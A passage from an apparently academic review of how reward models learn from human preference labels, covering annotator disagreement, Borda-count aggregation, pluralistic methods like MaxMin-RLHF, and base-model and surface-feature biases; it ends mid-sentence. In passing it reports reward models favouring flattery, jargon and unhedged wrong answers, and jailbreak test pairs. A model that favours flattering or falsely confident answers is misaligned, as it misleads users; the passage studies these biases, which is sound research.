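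AI labellers have even more in common than human annotators do. In the study by Machidon and colleagues, three leading models from different companies agreed with each other 91.2% of the time, more often than the human annotators did. Their developers probably trained them on much of the same text, so the third model's verdict adds little independent evidence to the first two.

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, show how agreement can hide a fault in the rating scale itself. They had nine language models rate social media comments using ten questions from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, which researchers had built from the ratings of 11,143 people. They analysed the answers with a Rasch model, which separates the comment, the question and the rater:

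$$\log \frac{P(\text{answer } k)}{P(\text{answer } k-1)} = \theta_n - \delta_i - s_j - \tau_k$$

Here $\theta_n$ is the hatefulness of comment $n$, $\delta_i$ is the difficulty of question $i$, and $s_j$ is how hateful a comment must be before rater $j$ calls it hateful. The last term, $\tau_k$, is the threshold for moving up to answer $k$, such as from "agree" to "strongly agree". These thresholds should rise with each step.

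On the question about violence, the models' ratings agreed well, with an alpha of 0.758, but the thresholds were out of order. This means that at least one answer on the scale is never the most likely choice, whatever a comment's level of hatefulness, so a higher answer no longer reliably means a more violent comment. All nine models also rated comments as hateful more readily than the median human rater did, so their ratings could agree perfectly with each other and still differ from those of the people whose standard they were applying.

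### Two readings of "harmless"

Average ratings and agreement figures can both look good even when annotators have interpreted the question differently. Suppose a form asks whether each response is harmless. Half the annotators take "harmless" to mean that the response doesn't help anyone break the law, and the other half take it to mean that the response is kind.

| Response | Number | Annotators who read it as "legal" | Annotators who read it as "kind" |
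|---|---:|---|---|
| Legal and kind | 60 | Harmless | Harmless |
| Legal but unkind | 15 | Harmless | Harmful |
| Illegal but kind | 15 | Harmful | Harmless |
| Illegal and unkind | 10 | Harmful | Harmful |

Each group calls 75 responses harmless, so their averages are identical. Every annotator would give the same labels if asked again. Two annotators drawn at random agree 85% of the time, with a kappa of 0.60, which many developers would accept. Yet on the 30 responses for which the two readings conflict, the label depends entirely on which group the annotator belongs to.

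This is a failure of measurement invariance, the condition that a question means the same thing to different groups of raters. For any one response, the condition is

$$P(\text{harmless} \mid \theta, g) = P(\text{harmless} \mid \theta)$$

where $\theta$ is how lenient a rater is overall and $g$ is the rater's group. Once leniency is known, the group should make no difference. The usual test looks for differential item functioning: it matches people from different groups who have the same overall standing, then compares their answers to one item at a time. Here everyone is equally lenient, so the matching is already done, and the test would flag exactly those 30 responses. A developer who read them would soon see the pattern.

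*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) applies this test to language models taking a safety benchmark. It compares models of equal estimated ability and checks whether they still differ on particular items. Closed models passed 77.6% of the items on average and open-weight ones 50.7%, but that gap alone doesn't show differential item functioning, because the closed models may be better at refusing harmful requests. In the "harmless" example, by contrast, the averages are equal but there are large differences on single items.

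*The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) compared hate speech ratings from older and younger annotators, and from people who scored high or low on each of five personality traits. The groups' answers didn't meet a demanding standard called strict invariance. A group can fail this standard merely by giving noisier answers, which weakens the evidence that the groups understood the questions differently. The paper also cautions that the patterns don't directly show how people's beliefs about hate speech differ.

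In a related test of their nine models, Sachdeva and Boudol added a term to the Rasch formula to represent the group each comment targeted. Of 126 model-group combinations, 82 showed a significant difference. All nine models rated comments about Muslims as hateful more readily than their general strictness predicted, and they generally did so less readily for comments about gay people. An overall agreement score would not have shown these differences because it averages across groups.

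To test for differential item functioning, a developer has to know which groups to compare, and people who read "harmless" as "legal" may have no age, gender or nationality in common. If one group's reading lowers its ratings of every response by the same amount, the matching step will treat that as ordinary strictness. The test also can't distinguish a different reading of a word from a different moral view, since some annotators may understand that the form means kindness and still think only the law matters.

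Ghafouri and colleagues stress this last distinction because the remedies differ. If people hold different values, a developer might adapt the assistant to each user, but if they read the question differently, the developer should fix the question. In the example, the form could ask separately whether a response helps someone break the law and whether it is kind. If both groups then gave the same answers, that would show that the word "harmless" had caused the apparent dispute. The developer would still have to decide which of the two qualities the norm was about.

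### Adding a reference panel

No statistic calculated from the annotators' labels alone can show whether they applied the intended norm, so a developer needs a reference panel. Suppose the panel consists of pharmacists, 90% of whom choose the honest response B. The table shows how often two annotators would agree and how often an annotator would agree with a panel member.

| Annotators who choose A | Two annotators agree | An annotator and a panel member agree |
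|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 82% | 18% |
| 73% | 61% | 32% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 82% | 82% |

Annotators agree with each other equally in the first and last rows, but nearly everybody breaks the norm in one row and follows it in the other. In the first two rows, the annotators who agree more with each other agree less with the panel.

Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) made such a comparison with real annotators in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*. The expert group consisted of highly educated staff with several rounds of annotation training, and the external group came from the general public. Both groups judged the same 209 pairs of responses and could prefer either response or call the pair equal. They gave the same answer 70% of the time and opposite answers only 4.5% of the time, so in most of the remaining cases one group preferred one response and the other called the pair equal. Agreement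 rose to 77% when the team considered only the items with a preference.

The team also had GPT-4 judge 85 items, deliberately picked to focus on those that the two human groups disputed. GPT-4 agreed with the experts on 64% and with the external group on 44%. Because of how the items were picked, the 64% isn't comparable with the 70%, though the paper sets them side by side as though AI annotators were further from the experts than people were. The selection may have been milder than it sounds, since the experts differed from both GPT-4 and the external group on only 9% of the items, which implies that the two human groups agreed on at least 62%. The items covered subjects such as general knowledge, logic and mathematics, where experts have a clear advantage because they are more likely to know the right answer. The result doesn't show how far trained staff and the public would differ about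 fairness or candour.

A panel's agreement with the annotators is informative only to the extent that the panel is independent of the annotators' instructions. Disagreement within the panel also limits the test, as disagreement among the annotators does. In the supplement example, a reward model could match at most 90% of the panel's individual verdicts, by always preferring the honest response.

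A developer can also ask panel members for their reasons. For 350 conversations, *DICES* includes the crowd's safety ratings and those of trust and safety experts, with an explanation for each expert rating. A developer can use these explanations to check whether an expert who disagreed with the crowd was applying the norm or her own preference.

Sometimes the panel will split, as the psychiatrists did. If its members understand the written norm the same way and still reach different verdicts, the norm doesn't settle the case, and the developer can't mark a reward model right or wrong on it. The developer can make the norm more specific, which means taking a side in the dispute, or leave the case out of the test and report how many cases were left out for this reason.

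## How conflicting judgements become a single score

With only two responses to compare, a reward model can reproduce the annotators' split exactly, as in the supplement example. With three responses, the scores have to fit three splits at once, one for each pair, and often no set of scores can fit them all. Training then produces a compromise that follows an eighteenth-century voting rule, so developers who pool labels are using that rule whether or not they mean to.

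### Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but that the reward model can't see. An annotator's identity is hidden context when a developer pools labels without names. So is the instruction she was following, if the dataset mixes several. They proved that, with hidden context, the usual training loss ranks responses by Borda count, which adds up the share of people who prefer a response to each of its rivals:

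$$B(a) = \sum_{b \neq a} p(a,b)$$

Here $p(a,b)$ is the share who prefer $a$ to $b$. The reason is fairly simple. The loss reaches its minimum when each response's predicted win rates add up to the same total as its actual ones:

$$\sum_{b \neq a} \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))}} = \sum_{b \neq a} p(a,b)$$

A response has a higher predicted total only if it has a higher score, so the scores rank the responses in the same order as the Borda counts. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces this identity to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results.

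The theorem assumes that the developer has unlimited comparisons, samples every pair equally often, and uses a network that can give each response any score. No real project meets these conditions exactly, but they isolate how the loss combines conflicting judgements.

Suppose the supplement question has a third response, C, which tells the user to ask a doctor and doesn't mention the evidence. Sixty per cent of annotators want a firm answer and rank the responses A, B, C. The other 40% care most about accuracy and would rather see no answer than a misleading one, so they rank the responses B, C, A.

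| Comparison | Annotators who prefer the first | Share predicted by the fitted scores |
|---|---:|---:|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

The summed win rates are 1.2 for A, 1.4 for B and 0.4 for C. The honest response B therefore gets the highest score, about 0.3 above A, although most people put A first. If the developer removes C, A gets the higher score because 60% of people prefer it to B. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example about colours with the same pattern of votes, in which red wins although three of five people put blue first.

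The first result matches the honesty norm only by accident, since no annotator's opinion of A or B changed when C disappeared. Halpern and colleagues give a version of the theorem that allows uneven sampling. It implies that B comes out ahead of A only if refusals like C make up more than a fifth of the responses sampled. If 73% of annotators had put A first, the threshold would be 46%. The same annotators could therefore produce a reward model that favours honesty if the developer's language model often refused while generating the training data, or one that favours the opposite if it rarely refused.

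Paraphrases have a similar effect. Language models tend to produce the same answer in many wordings, and each wording counts as another rival. If the developer added three paraphrases of A to the original three responses, C would fall to a sixth of the sample and A would win. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix by Procaccia and colleagues that gives less weight to responses with many near-duplicates. Someone still has to decide what counts as a near-duplicate. "It prevents colds" and "It may prevent colds" are close in wording, but it may be that only one satisfies the honesty norm.

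### What the voting rule favours and ignores

Borda count favours options that are broadly acceptable. Response B wins in the example because nobody ranks it last, while 40% rank A last. Critics have long complained that the rule favours bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that this could be why some assistants feel like "the safe average", even without explicit safety training. This is plausible but hard to separate from other explanations, because developers also deliberately train assistants to be cautious.

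Comparisons also don't record how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions assistant whose users mostly come from well-off families. Most users would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The reward model therefore learns to favour answers that omit it, even though the few users who need the grant lose far more from the omission than the others gain.

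A better training method can't fully fix this, because the labels don't record how strongly annotators prefer one answer to another. Suppose half of a population values B three points above A and the other half values it one point below. On average, B is better by one point. In another population, half value B one point above A and the other half value it three points below, so B is worse by one point on average. Both populations split 50–50 when asked to choose. Collecting more information from each annotator can help. According to Halpern and colleagues, a developer with one comparison per annotator can't tell an indifferent population from a sharply divided one, but a developer with two comparisons per annotator can, if the annotators' preferences have a fairly simple structure. This requires recording which labels came from the same person.

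Under Borda count, annotators can also help their favourite win by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% in the example claimed to prefer C to B, their favourite, A, would win with 1.2, against 1.0 for C and 0.8 for B. Paid contractors probably have little reason to do this, and no way of knowing which rivals the developer sampled. Organised users who rate a public chatbot's answers might have both a reason to misreport and a way of knowing the rivals.

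### Other rules and their problems

Some developers take the majority verdict on each pair before training. This replaces Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head contests they win. In the example, A beats both other responses and gets the highest score, so a step that looks like routine data cleaning reverses the result.

The number of labels per pair may matter too. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) cites a proof by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF does respect majorities if a single person labels each comparison, which is how InstructGPT's developers collected most of their labels. It isn't obvious which theorem better describes a real reward model. A network that treats similar prompts alike would in effect pool their labels, which probably brings it closer to the Borda result.

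Majority preferences can also form a cycle. Dong and colleagues give an example in which two thirds of annotators prefer the first response to the second, two thirds prefer the second to the third, and two thirds prefer the third to the first. This can happen even when every annotator is consistent. To fit these splits, each response would have to score $\ln 2$, or about 0.7 points, higher than the next one in the cycle, which is impossible because the gaps around a cycle must add up to zero. The best fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts an even split on every pair. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that such a cycle must exist whenever no response beats all the others.

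An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, drops scores altogether. It trains the policy to do as well as possible against any rival policy, judged by the share of people who prefer its responses. On a symmetrical cycle of three responses, it would give each one a third of the time. In the supplement example, it would always give A, because a majority prefers A to each other response. It represents majorities more faithfully than a score can, but it doesn't help a designer whose norm the majority doesn't share.

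A real network can't score each response independently, because all its scores depend on the same parameters. Halpern and colleagues explain a proof by Ge and colleagues that a reward model can therefore rank two responses the wrong way round even when every annotator agrees about them. Adjusting the parameters to fit many other comparisons can reverse an unusual one. The proof covers networks in which only a final layer is trained on top of fixed features, and it shows that such cases exist, not that they are common. Dong and colleagues report that Hollender and Kraiczy found a way of reweighting the loss that prevents this failure.

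Nearly all of these results are mathematical, but Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained a model on artificial data in which a hidden variable affected some options. The model's scores closely matched the Borda counts. This confirms the theorem under near-ideal conditions, but it doesn't show how often pooling puts two responses in the wrong order in a real preference dataset.

### Several acceptable answers

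Annotators comparing two responses have to choose one even when they would accept both. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked people in Malaysia to judge each response separately. They chose the country because its ethnic, religious and regional groups can have different and equally legitimate views on a question. For example, one person might say Malaysia became independent in 1957, when the Federation of Malaya did, while another might say 1963, when Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore joined Malaya to form Malaysia.

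The final dataset had 20 participants and 107 prompts, which the team based on topics from Malaysian forums, social media and podcasts. Three language models each wrote one response to every prompt. Three randomly assigned participants marked each response as acceptable or not and wrote a short reason. On 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two responses were each acceptable to at least two of the three participants. The team calls the extra responses "hidden consensus" because a method that keeps only the most accepted response would discard them.

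The figure is striking until one works out what chance would produce. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses they rated, or 64.9%. Suppose every acceptance were an independent event with that probability $p$. The chance that at least two of three participants accept a given response would be

$$q = p^2(3 - 2p) \approx 0.72$$

The same formula, with $q$ in place of $p$, gives the chance that at least two of the three responses reach a majority. It comes to 80%, or 86 prompts, against the 85 that the team found. The number of responses each participant accepted per prompt is also close to what independence predicts:

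| Responses accepted | Expected from independent acceptances | Observed |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 14 | 6 |
| One | 77 | 90 |
| Two | 142 | 140 |
| Three | 88 | 85 |

The main difference from what was expected is that participants less often rejected every response, perhaps because they tended to look for at least one they could accept.

Participants accepted more than one response in 70% of their judgements, so the study does show that people often find several answers acceptable. A form that asked them to compare responses would have hidden this. But the 79% figure follows almost entirely from how readily participants accepted responses in general, so it isn't evidence that distinct cultural frames influenced their judgements. It doesn't rule such frames out either, because people who accept responses for cultural reasons can produce similar totals.

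To address the objection that participants were accepting responses indiscriminately, Chua and colleagues calculated how often each participant's acceptances fell on responses with majority support. The rates were between 71% and 100%, and they weren't noticeably lower for people who accepted more responses. But a participant's own vote counts towards the majority, so only one of the other two has to agree. If acceptances were independent, at least one would agree 88% of the time, however many responses the participant accepted.

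They also report that keeping a single winner per prompt changes which response looks most popular. Responses labelled A won 57 prompts and those labelled B won 36, although the B responses received more acceptances overall (220 against 212). But 44 prompts had no single most accepted response, so much of A's lead could come from how the team broke ties.

The written reasons are separate and possibly better evidence. The paper summarises four examples. In one, about a private company's use of Bahasa Melayu, the national language, participants accepted a response because it explained the tension between national identity and business norms. In another, about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, they accepted a response that balanced moral principle against career obligations. These reasons are coherent and refer to local concerns, which suggests that participants were not clicking at random.

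The four examples are weaker evidence of conflicting frames. In each one, all three participants accepted the response that a single-winner method would keep, including those who also liked the one it would discard. Several of the reasons participants gave were that an answer was balanced or realistic, which people anywhere might say. The team chose the examples as illustrations and had told participants to expect disagreement. It also reports that the responses sometimes converged on hedged positions, so some prompts may have had two acceptable answers because the two were much alike.

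The team could learn more from the reasons it already has by having coders who don't know who wrote each reason record which considerations it appeals to. If people who accepted different responses to the same prompt appealed to different values, and these differences followed region or religion, the cultural explanation would have real support. Detecting such a pattern would probably take a larger study, because this one had 20 participants and several were the only member of their ethnic group.

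A reward model scores every response, so it can give two good answers nearly the same score. The policy trained on those scores then concentrates on the highest-scoring answer. This is often harmless for an intended norm such as honesty, because an assistant can be honest without producing every honest answer. Training fails to preserve the norm when an unacceptable answer scores above an acceptable one.

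### Keeping disagreement in the model

Several methods try to preserve disagreement instead of averaging it away. Siththaranjan and colleagues train reward models that give each response a range of possible scores. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) trains a separate reward model for each group of people and then optimises the policy for whichever group is worst served. Personalised reward models learn to score responses differently for each user. These methods would lead to quite different behaviour in the supplement example.

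| Method | Response it favours | What the developer still has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| One score from pooled comparisons | B | Which responses to sample |
| Majority verdict on each pair, then one score | A | Whose votes make up the majority |
| Distributional model, judged by its low scores | B | How low to look |
| *MaxMin-RLHF* with two groups | B two thirds of the time, A one third | Which groups to recognise and how to compare their scores |
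| Personalised scores | A for 60% of users, B for 40% | Which questions to leave to the user |

The simpler of the two distributional models gives each response a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$. The probability that one response beats another is

$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative bell curve. A response that divides people should get a large spread. The other version divides the range of scores into ten levels and estimates the probability of each. A developer can then rank responses by a low quantile, meaning a score that the response has only a small chance of falling below, and so avoid responses that some annotators or instructions would condemn.

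Siththaranjan and colleagues tested both versions on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness labels. The prompts originally indicated which instruction the annotators had followed, so the team had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data under the opposite instruction. They calculated how much of the variation in scores the visible text explained. With the simpler model, the text explained 89% of the variation for the helpfulness labels alone, 77% for the harmlessness labels alone and 53% for the mixture. The ten-level model gave lower figures in the same order. The method thus detected that the data mixed two standards without being given that information.

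They also collected 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick an assistant into harmful behaviour. Each pair had one safe response and one harmful one.

| Reward model trained on the mixed labels | Harmful response preferred | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread, ranked by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, ranked by lowest 1% | 20.3% | 66.4% |
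| Ten levels, ranked by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten levels, ranked by lowest 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Both distributional models did slightly worse than the ordinary one until the team ranked responses by their low scores. The improvement for the ten-level model is convincing, but the improvement for the mean-and-spread model was nine pairs out of 187, which could be chance.

Ranking by low scores worked here because the designers wanted harmlessness to override helpfulness on these prompts. The same rule would let any minority veto a response it strongly disliked, including people who strongly dislike being told that the evidence is mixed. A large spread in scores is also hard to interpret, because guessing can produce one as easily as a moral dispute. Models of this general type did only moderately well when Zhang and colleagues used them to find disputed pairs.

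*MaxMin-RLHF* starts from an egalitarian principle that it takes from Amartya Sen, that society should maximise the utility of whoever has least. Its objective is

$$\max_{\pi} \; \min_{u} \; F_u(\pi) - \beta\, D(\pi, \pi_{\text{start}})$$

where $F_u(\pi)$ is the average score that group $u$'s reward model gives to the policy's responses, and the last term is the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. This protects a minority that pooled training might ignore. For the supplement question, suppose each group gives two points to its favourite response, one to its second choice and none to its last. Always giving B would leave the larger group with one point. If we ignore the penalty, the best policy gives A a third of the time, which leaves each group with an average of 1.33 points. An assistant trained this way would deliberately give the dishonest answer to one user in three,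 because that is the fairest division between people who want it and people who don't.

The method also needs scores that mean the same thing for each group, and comparisons don't provide them. Because the zero point of a reward model is arbitrary, one group's scores could all sit ten points above another's, and that group would never count as the worst off. A developer has to set a common scale, which means deciding how much weight to give one group's dissatisfaction relative to another's. The method also has practical drawbacks, since it requires several reward models and can make training unstable (*MPO*, 2025).

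Halpern and colleagues describe a method from their earlier work that does not use predefined groups. The method fits a small set of reward models whose combined votes reproduce the observed split on each pair. The developer can then show users several answers, draft a consensus statement, match each user to one model, or pick a model at random. Each option settles the disagreement differently, so the developer still has to choose a rule, but at a later stage.

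Personalised models go furthest in preserving individual rankings that any pooled score would lose. Nobody has enough data to train a separate network for each user, so these methods typically learn a few shared scoring components and use a handful of each user's choices to estimate how much weight that user gives each component. Personalisation works well for tone, length or technical level, but Halpern and colleagues warn that it can also narrow what people read and reinforce what they already think, and they cite calls to limit it. Under the honesty norm, a user who likes firm answers could reasonably get shorter sentences, but not a false claim about the supplement.

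### When a single score is appropriate

*MaxMin-RLHF* argues that a single reward model can't align a system with diverse preferences, which is hard to dispute as a claim about preferences. But a designer who intends one norm isn't trying to represent diverse preferences. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) explains that the principles used to judge voting rules are meant for situations without a "ground truth". The honesty norm, however, gives a right answer about A and B, so the people who prefer A have no claim to a third of the replies.

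A single score can recover that answer if the annotators are all applying the norm and their mistakes don't favour particular responses. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved a similar result. Ordinary training ranks responses by their average value when the hidden differences between raters amount to random noise that has the same distribution for every response and meets some mild conditions. Suppose every annotator judges by honesty, which ranks the responses B, C, A, and picks the wrong response in a tenth of comparisons. B then beats each rival 90% of the time, and C beats A 90% of the time. Because the annotators agree on the standard, the Borda order is B, C, A whatever mix of responses the developer samples.

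Annotators who are swayed by a firm tone don't meet this condition, because their mistakes all favour A. A distributional or group-wise model wouldn't correct these mistakes either, because it would represent the preference for a firm tone as another legitimate perspective.

Designers often intend more than one norm, as Anthropic did with helpfulness and harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that a developer who knows which instruction produced each label can train a separate reward model for each norm and combine the scores explicitly. The designers then set the trade-off as a number they can defend, and they can test each score against its own norm. If the instruction isn't recorded, the trade-off depends on how many labels of each kind the dataset happens to contain and which responses the annotators compared.

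## What a reward model learns beyond its labels

Even if the designers hired suitable annotators, asked them the right question and pooled their answers sensibly, the labels would cover only the responses that the annotators compared. A network with billions of parameters can fit those labels in many ways that give different scores to responses no annotator saw. If the honest response in every comparison also happened to be the longer one, a reward model that had learned to reward length would fit the labels as well as one that had learned to reward honesty.

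Annotators don't choose the base model from which training starts or the surface features, such as length or a firm tone, that tend to accompany the preferred answers, but both affect what the reward model learns.

### Scoring every possible one-word answer

Most tests of a reward model use examples that a researcher thought of in advance. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) instead asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each of ten openly available reward models score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. (A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, usually a short word or part of one.) This exhaustive token search covered about 128,000 tokens for models built on Meta's Llama 3 and about 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma 2. The team took the ten models from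 RewardBench, a public leaderboard.

Two of the ten models came from the same developer. The one built on Gemma scored "LOVE" and "felicity" highest, and the one built on Llama scored "freedom" highest. The Gemma model gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence. The Llama model's lowest scores went mostly to fragments of computer code, but its second-lowest went to "homosexuals". The team suspects that words for minority groups appear disproportionately in the unsafe or rejected responses used for training, so the network learned to penalise the words themselves.

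For an independent comparison, the team used EloEverything, a website where volunteers see two items taken from Wikipedia and answer "Which do you rank higher?" About 12,500 users had made 1.8 million such choices between some 7,500 items. The average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between a reward model and these users was 0.29. Ignoring ties, a reward model therefore put two items in the same order as the users roughly 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Two reward models agreed on roughly 78% of pairs.

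| Item | Users' rank | Average rank across the ten reward models |
|---|---:|---:|
| Universe | 1 | 320 |
| Technology | 48 | 634 |
| Human sexual activity | 45 | 5,913 |
| Black people | 203 | 6,591 |

The low correlation doesn't show that the reward models broke an ethical norm, because the users were volunteers, not a reference panel applying anyone's intended norm. They saw pictures, and "rank higher" could mean "more important" as easily as "better", which may be why the universe came first.

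The result for "Black people" is more worrying, but it also has a more innocent explanation. A designer might want a low score for any answer that names an ethnic group as the greatest thing ever, because it implies a ranking of groups. When the team searched for the lowest-scoring short token strings, "Jews" was among the results for both the greatest and the worst thing, which is what we would expect if the model penalised naming a group in any such ranking. Comparing the scores for majority and minority groups in the same ordinary sentence would help to distinguish this from devaluation of particular groups.

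The search also suggested that the base model affected the scores. Common words tended to score higher than rare ones, even after the team adjusted for how positive each word was. The adjusted effect was significant in two of the ten models for the question about the best thing and in eight for the question about the worst. Annotators presumably don't prefer an answer because its words are common, but predicting common words is a large part of what a base model learns.

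Reward models with the same base model also ranked tokens more similarly, but leaderboard rank explained these similarities much better than the base model did. Ten models are too few to separate rank from base, since the three highest-ranked models all used the largest Gemma and the next six all used Llama.

### Love and freedom

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested a more specific hypothesis on the same ten reward models. It used word lists that psychologists use to study two broad kinds of value. Agency words, such as "success" and "capability", concern a person's own goals, while communion words, such as "love" and "friends", concern relationships. The reward models scored these words as answers to 54 versions of the question, half asking for the greatest or best thing and half for the worst.

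On the positive questions, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The averages were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations apart (Cohen's d). If both sets of results followed a bell curve, a random draw from the higher set would be higher than one from the lower set about 61% of the time.

The pattern reversed on the negative questions, which rules out the possibility that each family simply gives higher scores to certain words whatever the question. The same check only partly supports the team's other results, which used a dictionary of words for five moral concerns. The differences for care words reversed as expected, but those for authority, loyalty and sanctity words pointed the same way whether the question asked for the best thing or the worst. Those three differences may reflect a preference for the words themselves rather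 than an assessment of what is good.

The Llama-based models' preference for agency is also only relative to the Gemma-based models. Their ten highest-scoring tokens still included more communion words than agency words, with averages of 3.7 and 2.3. The top ten for the Gemma-based models included five communion words and no agency words.

To find out where the difference came from, the team looked at the language models underneath. Both before and after their developers had trained them to follow instructions, Llama and Gemma assigned probabilities to the same words in the same pattern. The team also turned the difference between two language models into a kind of reward score:

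$$s = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p)$$

Here $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities that Gemma and Llama give to a word. The first factor keeps words that neither model would write from dominating the list, and the second is the log ratio that DPO also uses. On the question about the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama model with a Gemma model. The gap generally grew with model size, which is some evidence that the effect isn't limited to small models.

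### The same labels on different base models

Reward models downloaded from a leaderboard differ in many ways, so the team also trained its own. It started from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 2 billion, and trained both with the same labels, Bradley–Terry loss and settings. Studies of annotator groups need the reverse design, in which the base model stays fixed and the labels change.

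In a training run of about 77,000 comparisons, the difference between the two reward models was largest at the start. It shrank as the Gemma model scored agency words higher and the Llama model scored communion words higher, then stopped shrinking about a third of the way through. Across runs with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons, the difference was smaller after training on more data, and the source of the data had little effect. The team estimates that overcoming the difference between Llama and Gemma takes roughly 100,000 comparisons or more.

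Alibaba's Qwen, a third base model, didn't fit this pattern. A reward model built on it favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma one. The gap didn't close with about 100,000 comparisons and, if anything, seemed to widen during the 77,000-comparison run.

The gap was also large in two finished models by Yang and colleagues, one built on Gemma and one on Llama, which had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. Their training loss includes a term that preserves the network's ability to write text, and that term may also preserve the base model's leanings. Nobody has tested this by training the same models without it.

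These experiments are good evidence that a base model can affect a reward model's scores in ways the labels don't determine, but weaker evidence of how large the effect usually is. The team trained only one model for each combination of base model and data, and tracked the gap with a single question. It also used low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. Training every weight might remove more of the base model's influence.

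We also can't assume that 100,000 comparisons would be enough for other norms. Annotators comparing replies about recipes or computer code rarely have to choose between love and freedom, so most of the labels would constrain the scores for those values only indirectly. A few thousand comparisons between honest and dishonest answers might teach the reward model more about honesty than a much larger general dataset. If the labels rarely involve a norm, the reward model's treatment of it could stay close to the base model's.

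One-word answers make an exhaustive search possible, but reward models aren't trained on them and users seldom want them. A reward model that prefers "freedom" to "love" might rank two careful paragraphs about family obligations in the same order as one with the opposite preference. In the 2025 study, Christian and colleagues used an optimisation method to find longer high-scoring answers and saw similar patterns, but many of those answers were barely grammatical. The 2026 paper describes the differences among top-scoring words as differences in downstream behaviour. However, neither study trained a policy on the reward models, so it is unknown how much of this would carry over to an assistant's replies.

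### Editing one feature at a time

Surface features are hard to study in ordinary data because they tend to occur together. A longer answer often contains more information, more structure and more confident claims. Researchers usually address this with paired edits. They change one feature of a response, keep everything else as similar as they can and compare the reward model's scores for the two versions.

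Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, did this for five features, with 100 questions for each. A language model rewrote each response to exaggerate the feature. Rewriting can also change a text's polish or vocabulary, so the team had the model undo the exaggeration in a second rewrite and compared the two rewrites. Three people judged each pair, and the team took the majority's choice.

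The four reward models in the study preferred the exaggerated version more than 60% of the time on average, and their choice conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs. The results differed widely between features. Conflict was lowest for lists, which the reward models preferred to prose in 89.5% of pairs and people preferred at about the same rate. Conflict was highest, at over 50%, for jargon and vagueness.

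Flattery is the feature closest to an ethical norm, and on this test the reward models preferred it slightly less often than people did. The paper's much higher figures, 75% to 85%, are for general language models acting as judges. People split about evenly between flattering and neutral answers. The reward models conflicted with the human majority on 40.6% of the flattery pairs, whereas random choices would conflict on about half.

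The team then looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 of the comparisons used to train the reward models. When only one response contained jargon, the labels favoured it 54.4% of the time, and when only one contained a list, they favoured it 65.5% of the time. These features predicted the models' choices much better than they predicted people's, so the team concludes that reward models amplify subtle patterns in their training data.

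Part of this apparent amplification comes from the way the test counts. Suppose a network learned from the labels only that jargon wins 54.4% of the time. By the Bradley–Terry formula, it would give jargon a bonus of

$$\ln\frac{0.544}{0.456} \approx 0.18$$

points. In ordinary comparisons, other differences would usually outweigh this. In a paired edit, nothing else differs, so the version with jargon would win every time. A paired edit is therefore very good at detecting a bias and its direction, but the share of pairs won says little about its size. Reporting the average difference in score as well would help.

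Researchers can also change only the opening words of a text. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (Kumar, He and colleagues, 2025) treats these words as a distinct source of bias. Zhou and colleagues made this kind of edit when they placed hedges before questions about capital cities, and the hedges produced large differences in score without changing any fact.

### Doubt and disagreement

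An edit is easier to interpret when the correct answer is known. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, four of them recent and highly ranked, on questions about mathematics, general knowledge and common sense. It compared answers beginning "The answer is" with answers beginning "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". By the paper's standard, a plain correct answer should score highest, followed by a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer and a plain wrong answer.

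All five models scored wrong answers higher without a hedge than with one. Hedging a correct answer reduced the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6%. This is clearer evidence that the models fail the honesty norm than the earlier counts of hedges in preference data, because the wrong answer is wrong whatever an annotator thinks of its tone. However, the test used short factual questions and one stock phrase, whereas response B in the supplement example explains what is uncertain.

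The team could partly remove this bias without retraining. A reward model turns each response into a long list of numbers $h$ before computing a score. Averaging these lists over many hedged answers, averaging them over the same answers without hedges and subtracting one from the other gives a direction $p$, scaled to length one, that represents hedging. The team then removed that direction:

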